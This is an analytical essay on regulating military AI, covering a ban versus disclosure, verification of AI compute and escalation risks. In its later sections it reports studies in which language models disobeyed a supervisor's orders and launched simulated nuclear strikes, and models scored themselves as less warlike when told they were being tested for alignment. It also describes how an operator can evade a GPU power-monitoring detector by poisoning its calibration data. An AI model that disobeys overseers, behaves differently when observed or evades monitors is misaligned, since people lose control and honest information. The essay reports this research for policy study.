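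Even a ban this narrow could establish that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, and states could widen it later. The blinding-laser protocol was also narrow, but it covered weapons that were close to deployment, and no weapon known to be near deployment has all five of the features in China's definition. Negotiators could test Beijing's interest by removing the third feature, so that a ban would also cover weapons their owners can switch off. If China then withdrew its support, they could fairly conclude that it had supported the ban because the definition was narrow.

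### Whether investment predicts opposition

There seems to be no published quantitative study of whether investment in military AI predicts opposition to a ban. The closest is Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of Support for a Ban on Killer Robots* (2021), a statistical study of why some states support a preventive ban. It appeared before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the UN votes since 2023 and the recent growth in military AI budgets, so it cannot show how those budgets affect states' positions now.

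The October 2026 vote allows a rough comparison. Assuming that all ten states in the table voted, 30 per cent of them (three) opposed the resolution, compared with about 1 per cent (two) of the other 167 voters. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were only five opponents, and the ten states were hand-picked and include the best-known critics of a treaty. The other two opponents, Belarus and North Korea, are close partners of Russia, so alliances may explain some of the votes as well as weapons do.

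To avoid circular reasoning, a study would have to measure investment in military AI from budgets or contracts rather than diplomats' statements. This is difficult because China does not publish a military AI budget, and American figures mix autonomous systems with ordinary drones and supplies. The study would have to compare states with similar alliances and similar records on other arms treaties, since some governments distrust all such treaties. It would also have to separate support for talks from support for a binding text.

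Following individual states over time would help more than another comparison between them. If military value drives opposition, governments should become more hostile to a ban as they buy and use more autonomous weapons. Israel's move from abstention to opposition fits this pattern, but India's move away from opposition does not, since there is little sign that its interest in the weapons has fallen.

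### What would test willingness to disclose

Diplomats could learn more by making two rivals a concrete offer than by holding another summit. For example, the United States and China could consider a two-year trial in the western Pacific. Each would give a week's notice of any exercise with more than 50 armed uncrewed boats or aircraft, answer the other's questions within two days, and report any craft that went out of control. Neither would have to reveal software or give up a weapon.

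The same governments should also be offered a ban on some of those craft in the same waters. Without this comparison, a refusal to disclose could reflect bad relations, and an acceptance could mean that the government would have agreed to almost anything. If both governments accepted the notices but rejected the ban, that would be good evidence for the permissive regime. If they rejected the notices as well as the ban, the regime's supporters would have to explain why its main advantage had made no difference.

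A government can sign and then send empty reports, so each side would need to compare the notices it received with its own radar and satellite records. Reports of failures would be more informative than reports of successful exercises. The trial would also have to continue through at least one tense period, because a state that shares information in calm months might stop when tensions rise and a mistake is most dangerous.

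Whether a state accepts either regime may depend on whether it leads in military AI, trails or is at war. Washington might accept notices because it expects Chinese satellites to see its boats anyway, while Beijing might refuse them because secrecy protects a weaker force. Ukraine could not announce where its drones will fly while Russia is trying to shoot them down, but it could later report accidents that endangered neighbouring countries.

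A smaller test of disclosure could begin without Russia, China or the United States. Miotto's proposal lets any OSCE state voluntarily add military AI to its yearly report, and the states that signed the A Coruña declaration have already agreed to share some information about oversight. Britain and France could each publish the types of AI system they use, the officials who approve them and the number of serious accidents in the past year. Both countries value military AI and risk much less by disclosing it than states at war do. If they published only general principles, there would be little reason to expect more from the United States or China.

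## Can a state show enough to reassure a rival without weakening itself?

Britain and France could each publish a count of serious AI accidents at little risk, but a rival would have to trust the figure. To check it, the rival would need to see records, software or bases, which might reveal things that would help it in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. Their mathematical model of the trade-off can also be used to examine what happens as a weapon becomes more valuable.

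### How Coe and Vaynman model the problem

Arming is expensive, and in principle two rivals could negotiate the same outcome without the expense. They rarely do, usually, it is said, because each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state could dispel the fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked, and they ask why states refuse to do so.

Their model has two states, which are dividing something that both want, such as territory or influence. One of them, the arming state, could secretly build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, wants to prevent that. They bargain over many rounds, and each round goes as follows:

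1. The monitor makes an offer or takes a costly step against the arming state, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all these steps as conflict, which ends the bargaining.
2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it may secretly try to arm. The attempt costs money and may fail.
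4. If the attempt succeeds, both states know at once. If it fails, the monitor may or may not detect it.

In an arms control deal, one state agrees not to arm, and its rival, the monitor, makes more generous offers in return. Access to the first state's territory makes cheating easier to detect. But inspectors may also find weaknesses or targets that improve the monitor's chances in a war, and the monitor may then prefer to attack. So there is a minimum level of openness that deters cheating and a maximum that the inspected state can safely allow. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal.

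If inspectors could learn only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however powerful the weapon. Coe and Vaynman reach the same main results in an online appendix, where they allow both states to arm.

### The detection condition and the safety condition

The table defines the symbols, which are simpler than Coe and Vaynman's. The values in the last column are illustrative and do not come from their article.

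| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next round counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| T | Everything the two states have to divide over all rounds, equal to 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| k | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.05 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt | 0.2 unaided, up to 1 with access |
| A | What conflict is worth to the monitor once it has access | 6 + (τ − 0.2) |
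| B | What conflict is worth to the arming state once it has given access | 2 − (τ − 0.2) |
| C | What the arming state gets with no deal and no access | 2 |
| N | What being armed is worth to the arming state | 6, 7 or 8 |
| S | What the two states save by avoiding conflict, equal to T − A − B | 2 |

A deal with inspections needs to meet two conditions, which together make up Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3. The detection condition is:

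δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − B) − k

The left side is what the arming state stands to lose by cheating. The monitor can offer the arming state at most S for good behaviour, and withdraws that reward if it learns of the cheating, which happens when the attempt succeeds or when the monitor detects a failed one. The right side is what the arming state hopes to gain by cheating, minus the cost of the attempt.

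The safety condition is:

1 + δA − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ T

Each state compares the deal with its best alternative. The monitor could exploit what it has learned and start a conflict, which is worth A to it. The arming state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, and the terms containing k, N and C give the value of doing so. The 1 is the value of the current round, which the states have already divided. If the two alternatives are together worth more than T, no division can satisfy both states.

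These forms apply when access makes the monitor prefer conflict to having no deal, as in this example. Otherwise, the no-deal values would replace A and B in S and in the detection condition.

### A worked example

If the two states make no deal, they end up in conflict. With the illustrative values, conflict gives the monitor 6 of the 10 units at stake and the arming state 2, and destroys the other 2. Every extra 0.1 of detection moves 0.1 of conflict value from the arming state to the monitor.

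Suppose that being armed is worth 6. The detection condition becomes 0.54 + 1.26τ ≥ 0.976 + 0.27τ, so the chance of detection must be at least 0.44. The safety condition becomes 9.05 + 0.9τ ≤ 10, which holds even when detection is certain. The same calculation for more valuable weapons gives:

| Value of being armed | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Range that supports a deal |
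|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | None |

The range disappears when being armed is worth slightly more than 7. A more valuable weapon raises the minimum because cheating is more rewarding. It also lowers the maximum because the arming state would gain more by expelling the inspectors, so the monitor has to offer it more to keep it in the deal.

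In the example, when the weapon is worth 8, the states fail to reach a deal because no amount of inspection is both sufficient and safe. Both would still be better off with a deal, since they would avoid a conflict that destroys 2 units. Lamberth and Scharre emphasise a different reason why bans on valuable weapons fail, which is that states want to keep them.

Changing the other numbers can make a deal possible again. If the monitor's own satellites and spies could detect 82 per cent of failed attempts, it could police a ban on the weapon worth 8 without inspectors. A deal with inspectors would also work if they learned less during inspections. If each unit of detection shifted only a quarter of a unit of conflict value, any level of detection above about 0.85 would support a deal. During the Cold War, the superpowers both relied on their own surveillance and limited what inspectors could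 learn.

### Satellites for SALT and a sensor for the INF Treaty

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The talks failed, but a few years later the two countries agreed to similar limits without inspectors in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos from space.

Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets took off from large, well-known launch centres. American intelligence could therefore tell them apart, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Both explanations fit the model, because in each a state can detect more on its own.

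Satellites were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles, because the missiles were relatively small and their launchers could move at night. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed that each side be allowed to inspect almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

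When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators narrowed the inspections. Inspectors would have access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The sensor only partly explains why Soviet leaders accepted inspections. They had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspectors might embarrass the army, but they would hardly change the balance of power. How much openness a state considers safe therefore depends partly on its politics.

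Misunderstanding this trade-off helped lead to war with Iraq. In the 1990s American officials took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as evidence that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly afraid of being overthrown. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was helping his opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. A government that refuses to open its military AI to a rival may also have nothing forbidden to hide.

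Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and much of their evidence is about what officials believed about the risks. The cases make it credible that the trade-off can prevent an agreement, but they cannot show how often it is the main obstacle.

### What changes when nothing is forbidden

Coe and Vaynman built their model to explain limits on arms, so applying it to a permissive transparency regime is an inference. Such a regime allows arming, so the detection condition, which requires a minimum chance of catching a state that arms, no longer applies. This is the regime's main advantage for valuable weapons. In the example, no level of openness supports a ban on a weapon worth 8, but the state that builds it could still reveal something about it.

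There is still a limit to how much a state can safely reveal, because whatever it reveals may help its rival in a war. Making military AI visible also saves less than a ban would, since both states keep paying for their own weapons and for their responses to each other's.

The model contains an argument against disclosure. Without a deal to limit arms, the arming state never gains by opening itself to monitoring. Openness improves the monitor's position in a conflict, so the monitor offers less or attacks. Coe and Vaynman also assume that states already reveal any information that would strengthen them, such as an impressive new weapon, so a disclosure agreement is useful only if it gets states to reveal things they would otherwise keep secret.

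A state might still choose disclosure to prevent accidental conflicts. This is the main aim of disclosure's supporters, but the model includes only deliberate conflicts. In the example, a state that raised its rival's chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.3 would lose 0.1 of conflict value. It would accept that loss if it expected to gain more from having fewer accidents or from what the rival disclosed in return.

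A state can also break a promise to disclose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China could train AI models of any size but would have to declare the largest training runs. Such an agreement would still need some minimum level of detection for undeclared runs. That level would probably be lower than for a ban, because a state usually gains less by hiding a permitted activity than by building a forbidden weapon.

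Daley calls advance warning of this kind a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still useful. He thinks two rivals might agree to it if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. If the leading state did expect that, it would lose by giving warning, so the value of military AI can lead a state to reject disclosure as well as a ban.

### Why military AI may fall into a "dead zone"

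How much a state risks by being open also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe assess this risk using two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly civilian equipment can be converted. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A monitor needs more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

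Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and military aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can often accept them | Cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites: the "dead zone" |

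Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide. They did not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Coe and Vaynman report that Britain feared inspections would reveal to foreigners how low its military stocks were.

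Cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 all fall into the dead zone. States have reached an arms control agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. They could not find a way to tell such a weapon from a spacecraft that docks with satellites to repair them, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to examine its spacecraft.

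Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because it has many uses and its purpose is hidden in code. This is a prediction, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that merely improve weapons. Including those would have overstated the evidence for their theory, because states have had little reason to negotiate about many of them.

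The prediction is more convincing for AI in general than for some military uses. A gunboat is easy to tell from a ferry, whether or not AI steers it. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) extends the theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and finds that the difficulty of telling military from civilian purposes varies as a model is built and put to use. Data and algorithms reveal little about a model's purpose. Computing power is the most promising input to monitor, although the same chips can be used for climate modelling or war planning.

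### Four ways to check a limit on military AI

Lamberth and Scharre describe four methods: inspecting the software, restricting a weapon's physical features, regulating its behaviour and controlling the computers that AI needs.

Inspecting the software is the most direct method and perhaps the least reliable. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, but AI has no equivalent. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

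Even an inspector who fully understood the software would know only what it did on the day of the inspection, since its owner could change it afterwards. Cheating on a missile treaty means building another missile, which is much slower and easier to detect than changing software.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest fitting weapons with devices that report any change to their software, or storing the permitted program in hardware that cannot be rewritten. But an army might improve its software just before a war for legitimate reasons, and the device's report could persuade its rival that it was cheating. A program that cannot be rewritten would stop the army from repairing faults quickly. Lamberth and Scharre expect inspection to remain a weak option until somebody solves these problems.

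Physical features are much harder to change than software. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban every armed drone below a certain weight, instead of only those with advanced software, and a monitor would not need to read any code. Cold War treaties similarly concentrated on missiles and bombers instead of warheads, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026). But a ban this broad would also cover drones that people steer by remote control, which many armies consider essential. States may therefore have to give up more military value to get a ban that is easier to check.

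Rules about behaviour, such as agreed signals for uncrewed boats, require a state to reveal less, because each navy can write its own software to follow them. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach for technologies in the dead zone. But a rival can detect a violation only after it has happened, and a software update could change a ship's behaviour overnight.

Controls on chips work best for the largest AI models, and only while developers are training them. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, so once somebody leaks or publishes it, these controls do little to stop others from using it.

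### What chip monitoring can detect

Most recent research on checking AI agreements concerns these large computing centres. The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who drew on 18 interviews with experts. A monitor would have to confirm four things:

- the state trained and used its declared models in the way it reported;
- those models have the properties that the agreement requires;
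- known data centres are doing no undeclared work;
- there are no hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could start using the human sources fairly soon, although a loyal or frightened workforce might keep a secret. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

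Finding hidden data centres is the most practical of the four tasks for a state working alone, because large sites need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The figure comes from a single analysis of public information and does not establish the smallest site that outsiders could detect. Researchers have also done little work on states that actively hide their sites.

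Researchers have made more experimental progress on detecting undeclared work in a known data centre. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A detection program learned the pattern of permitted work (running a finished model or sitting idle) and flagged anything different, without being given any examples of forbidden training.

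The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, even when the operator disguised the training in one of five ways. In a test where the chip alternated between permitted work and secret training, the program caught all 188 episodes of secret training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In two earlier studies from 2026, the programs instead learned to recognise training from examples. They were 97 and 98 per cent accurate, but some unfamiliar disguises cut detection sharply, in one case to 43 per cent.

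Kimpson also found a way to defeat the new method. The monitor has to record permitted work on the operator's own chip, and the operator can secretly run some training during the recording. Adding 18 short samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one kind of forbidden training completely. The monitor raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise.

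*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a way to prove mathematically that a secret system obeys a public rule. In principle, a navy could prove that a boat's control program never fires unless fired on, without showing anyone the program. The navy would still have to prove that the boat was running that program, so the method does not solve the problem of software updates.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a device to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between rival states. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes equipment that would record the data traffic of a computing centre in a way both sides could trust. States could not yet use either design to check a treaty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), ordinary visits to data centres are possible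 now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

All this work aims to make violations easier to detect while reducing what the monitor learns. If it succeeded, it could make agreements possible even on valuable systems. But it mostly doesn't address the systems that a weapons agreement would need to cover. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. The program that lets a drone recognise a tank could escape all six of their methods. Kimpson's sensor can detect whether a chip is training a model, but not whether the model will translate documents or select targets.

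### Why better monitoring may not produce an agreement

A sharper sensor may also be a better spying tool. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that new technology helps arms control most when a state can use it from outside its rival's borders, because the state then needs no permission and gains no new access. Inside the rival's borders, the monitoring state must be able to prove that a device collects only what the two sides agreed, and it may have to reveal how the device works, which is often secret too. New technology can also help states hide things, and a monitoring state that expects more hiding will demand more access.

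Daley fears that these effects will reinforce each other. Suppose China reports only how many chips a data centre is using. American analysts, helped by AI, could combine those reports with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out when Chinese laboratories are about to finish a new model. China would respond by reporting less. Washington would then be less sure that China was complying, and opponents of the agreement in Congress would demand more intrusive checks.

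Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to support a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. Neither number followed from the science, and the two sides also disagreed about other terms. The treaty they eventually signed did not ban underground tests.

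Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined government. Daley suggests that the two sides test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for two decades before the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, but two decades would be far too slow for AI.

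### Which uses of military AI a rival can observe

A rival can observe AI fairly well when it is part of a large machine or needs a large building but very poorly when it is only a program. The table applies the methods above to the main military uses.

| Use | What a rival can observe from outside | What stays hidden | A rule the rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed warships and large aircraft | Size, weapons, position and behaviour | Whether a person or a program is in control | Safe distances, signals and limits on weapons |
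| Small armed drones | Design and weapons, if it can examine one | Total numbers and current software | A ban on all armed drones below a certain weight |
| Targeting and other decision-support software | Very little, apart from the attacks that follow | What the software recommended and how carefully people reviewed it | None without inside access |
| AI in nuclear command and control | Almost nothing | Whether and how it affects warnings and decisions | None without inside access |
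| Training very large models | Buildings, power supply and some chip purchases | What the models are for | Declaration of large data centres |
| Training small military models | Almost nothing | Nearly everything | None without inside access |

A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to check because a rival usually cannot see whether a person or a program chooses the target. States could make the ban easier to check by extending it to remotely controlled weapons, but they would then be less likely to accept it. A disclosure agreement can avoid the problem by covering only what a rival can observe, as Shugart proposes.

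Neither regime has a good way to check AI in nuclear command and control. A state can easily promise that humans will make every launch decision, but Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could observe whether it kept the promise. If the state made the promise anyway, its rivals would have to judge it by their general knowledge of the country, from intelligence, defectors and what its officers say about their own procedures.

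Targeting software may be easier to check after an incident than before one. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could sometimes do the monitoring and report only whether a state had complied. After a disputed strike, a government could let a third party examine the records of that one decision, including what the software recommended, how old its information was and how long people spent reviewing the recommendation. This would reveal much less than permanent access to the system. But both sides would have to trust the investigators, and Iraq's experience with inspectors gives governments a reason not to.

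## Which regime does more to prevent escalation?

A third party can examine a disputed strike only after it has happened, but a regime has to work before a crisis or in its first hours to prevent escalation. The main concern here is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through accident, misreading or machine speed without any leader intending it.

Disclosure probably does more than a ban to contain accidents and misunderstandings in peacetime, if states also agree on how their forces should behave when they meet. A ban could do more to reduce the danger of machine speed and the fear of a surprise attack, but only if the main powers accepted it and kept to it in wartime. Neither regime does much to stop people from trusting software too readily.

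### Six routes to a wider conflict

The table compares a ban on autonomous weapons with a disclosure agreement that includes advance notices, incident reports and a hotline.

| Route | What a ban would change | What disclosure would change | What neither reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine speed | A person would have to approve each attack, which slows the fighting | Very little, because a phone call takes longer than an exchange of fire | Software that speeds up human decisions |
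| Malfunction | Removes faults in the forbidden weapons | The owner can explain a fault before the rival retaliates | The first minutes, when the crew on the spot decides alone |
| Misreading an uncrewed system's intent | Little, because a rival cannot see whether a person is steering | Signals, notices and a hotline give the rival a way to ask | A deliberate provocation that a government calls an accident |
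| Overtrust in a recommendation | Nothing, and armies may rely more on targeting software | States can compare how they train and supervise operators | The habits of tired or hurried staff |
| Fear of a disarming first strike | Helps if it covers the systems that hunt for missiles and submarines | Can calm or alarm, depending on what a state reveals | Ordinary sensors and missiles that pose the same threat |
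| Arms racing | Ends the race in one class of weapon, if states comply | Can correct exaggerated fears or give a rival something to match | Progress in civilian AI |

These entries are judgements, because no group of states has tried either regime with military AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that researchers have hardly tested the claim that AI makes conflict more likely. Researchers have now done experiments on overtrust and on how language models handle crises, but the claims about speed and arms racing still rest mostly on argument.

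### Speed and rushed weapons

Chinese scholars call combat too fast for people to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warned in 2021 that at such speeds a small mistake, such as firing on one's own side, could grow into a catastrophe before anyone stepped in. Commanders might reluctantly hand control to machines, because a rival whose machines decide faster could win even if the decisions are poor.

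In a 2020 RAND wargame with human players, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. That was one game, played before most of today's systems existed. The result supports a ban more than disclosure, since a hotline is of little use in a fight that lasts seconds. But if Shugart is right that both sides would drop such limits in a large war, a ban would fail when speed matters most.

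Targeting software, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover, also makes people faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day.

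Shereshevsky worries mainly about destruction. Armies have never attacked everything the law allows, partly because they could not find it all, and software removes that limit. The same change could widen a war, because an army that hits thousands of targets in the first days leaves diplomats little time to stop the fighting. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. For example, the law could presume a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. This would restrict how armies use the software without banning it.

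Speed also matters before a war, when rivals may cut testing short for fear of falling behind. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured in time. In 2021 CNAS, which gives this example, called talk of an AI arms race overblown because military spending on AI was modest. The Pentagon's latest budget request makes that judgement look dated. A ban would remove the reason to rush one class of weapon. Disclosure could show a rival that the other side is testing its weapons properly, but also that the rival is behind.

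### Whether soldiers trust software too much

Two recent experiments on military personnel found less automation bias than many legal scholars feared. The scholars assume that this bias will lead officers to approve whatever a targeting program recommends.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which the experimenters had randomly made right or wrong. Participants could then change their answers.

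In the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9 per cent. When the AI was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of civilians followed it, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested.

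Kahn and colleagues report that civilians and cadets both rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure includes people who already had the right answer and no reason to change it, so it is weak evidence of widespread distrust. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

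For *Black Box Warfare*, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the software gave more detailed reasons.

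Distrust of automated systems can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

None of these participants had worked through hundreds of recommendations under fire, and people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that, in a real campaign, staff trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike. Orders can also matter more than psychology. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers approved targets within seconds were probably wrong, and that the commanders' rules determined how much doubt was acceptable. A ban on autonomous weapons would not change such rules. States could disclose them, but the enemy would then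 learn something about whom they were willing to strike.

### Language models in simulated crises

To test whether AI itself favours escalation, researchers have had language models play national leaders. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models ran countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear strikes were rare. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

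The most elaborate recent test comes from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, who set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 nuclear crises with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. They assessed the situation and their opponent.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.

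The models picked from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game imitated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and it disclosed the change only to that model.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent became less aggressive only a quarter of the time.

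Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate attacks. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but twice it chose a lesser nuclear step that an accident turned into all-out war. This supports the case for a hotline and incident reports. But the models sometimes treated an accident as an advantage because it made them look reckless. A real government might likewise stay silent about a fault if it thought its rival's fear was useful.

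League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and had two AI players handle a border dispute between nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

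*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios written by experts. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Strikes alone were much rarer, at 1.9 per cent for the model that chose them most. When asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

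These low rates conflict less with Payne's 95 per cent than they appear to, because a long game gives players many chances to escalate. Suppose each player has a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on any turn, independently of earlier turns. In a game of 22 turns, about the average for Payne's games without a deadline, two players make 44 choices. The chance of at least one nuclear strike is then 1 − 0.98⁴⁴, or about 59 per cent. In a real crisis the choices would depend on one another, but a small risk per decision can still add up to a large one over a long confrontation.

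### From simulated crises to real ones

Payne points out that nobody proposes to let a language model decide on nuclear war. The simulations matter because a model may summarise the intelligence or draft the options that a leader sees. They are weaker evidence of what the leader would then do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted with the scenario.

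Small changes in wording can greatly change the results. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time without a deadline and every time with one. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear decision in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. This is a problem for the proposal by Shoker and colleagues that states share test results or run joint tests. A model could look cautious in front of a rival's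 observers and give more aggressive advice in use, even if its owner did not intend to deceive anyone.

People are also hard to test. League and Dawson note that wargames encourage human players to take more action than real leaders would, and that there has been no nuclear war to check any of the results against. Human wargames have still influenced policy. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), a 1983 American game called Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange and helped turn officials against the idea that they could control nuclear escalation.

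None of these simulations compared a ban with disclosure, so they don't show which regime does more to prevent escalation. Payne's game could test this with modest changes. In one version, the researcher would remove some of the weapons available to players. In another, both sides would learn when an accident had happened. If the second version led to fewer nuclear strikes, that would be the first direct evidence that incident reports help, though only for AI players.

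### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement requires

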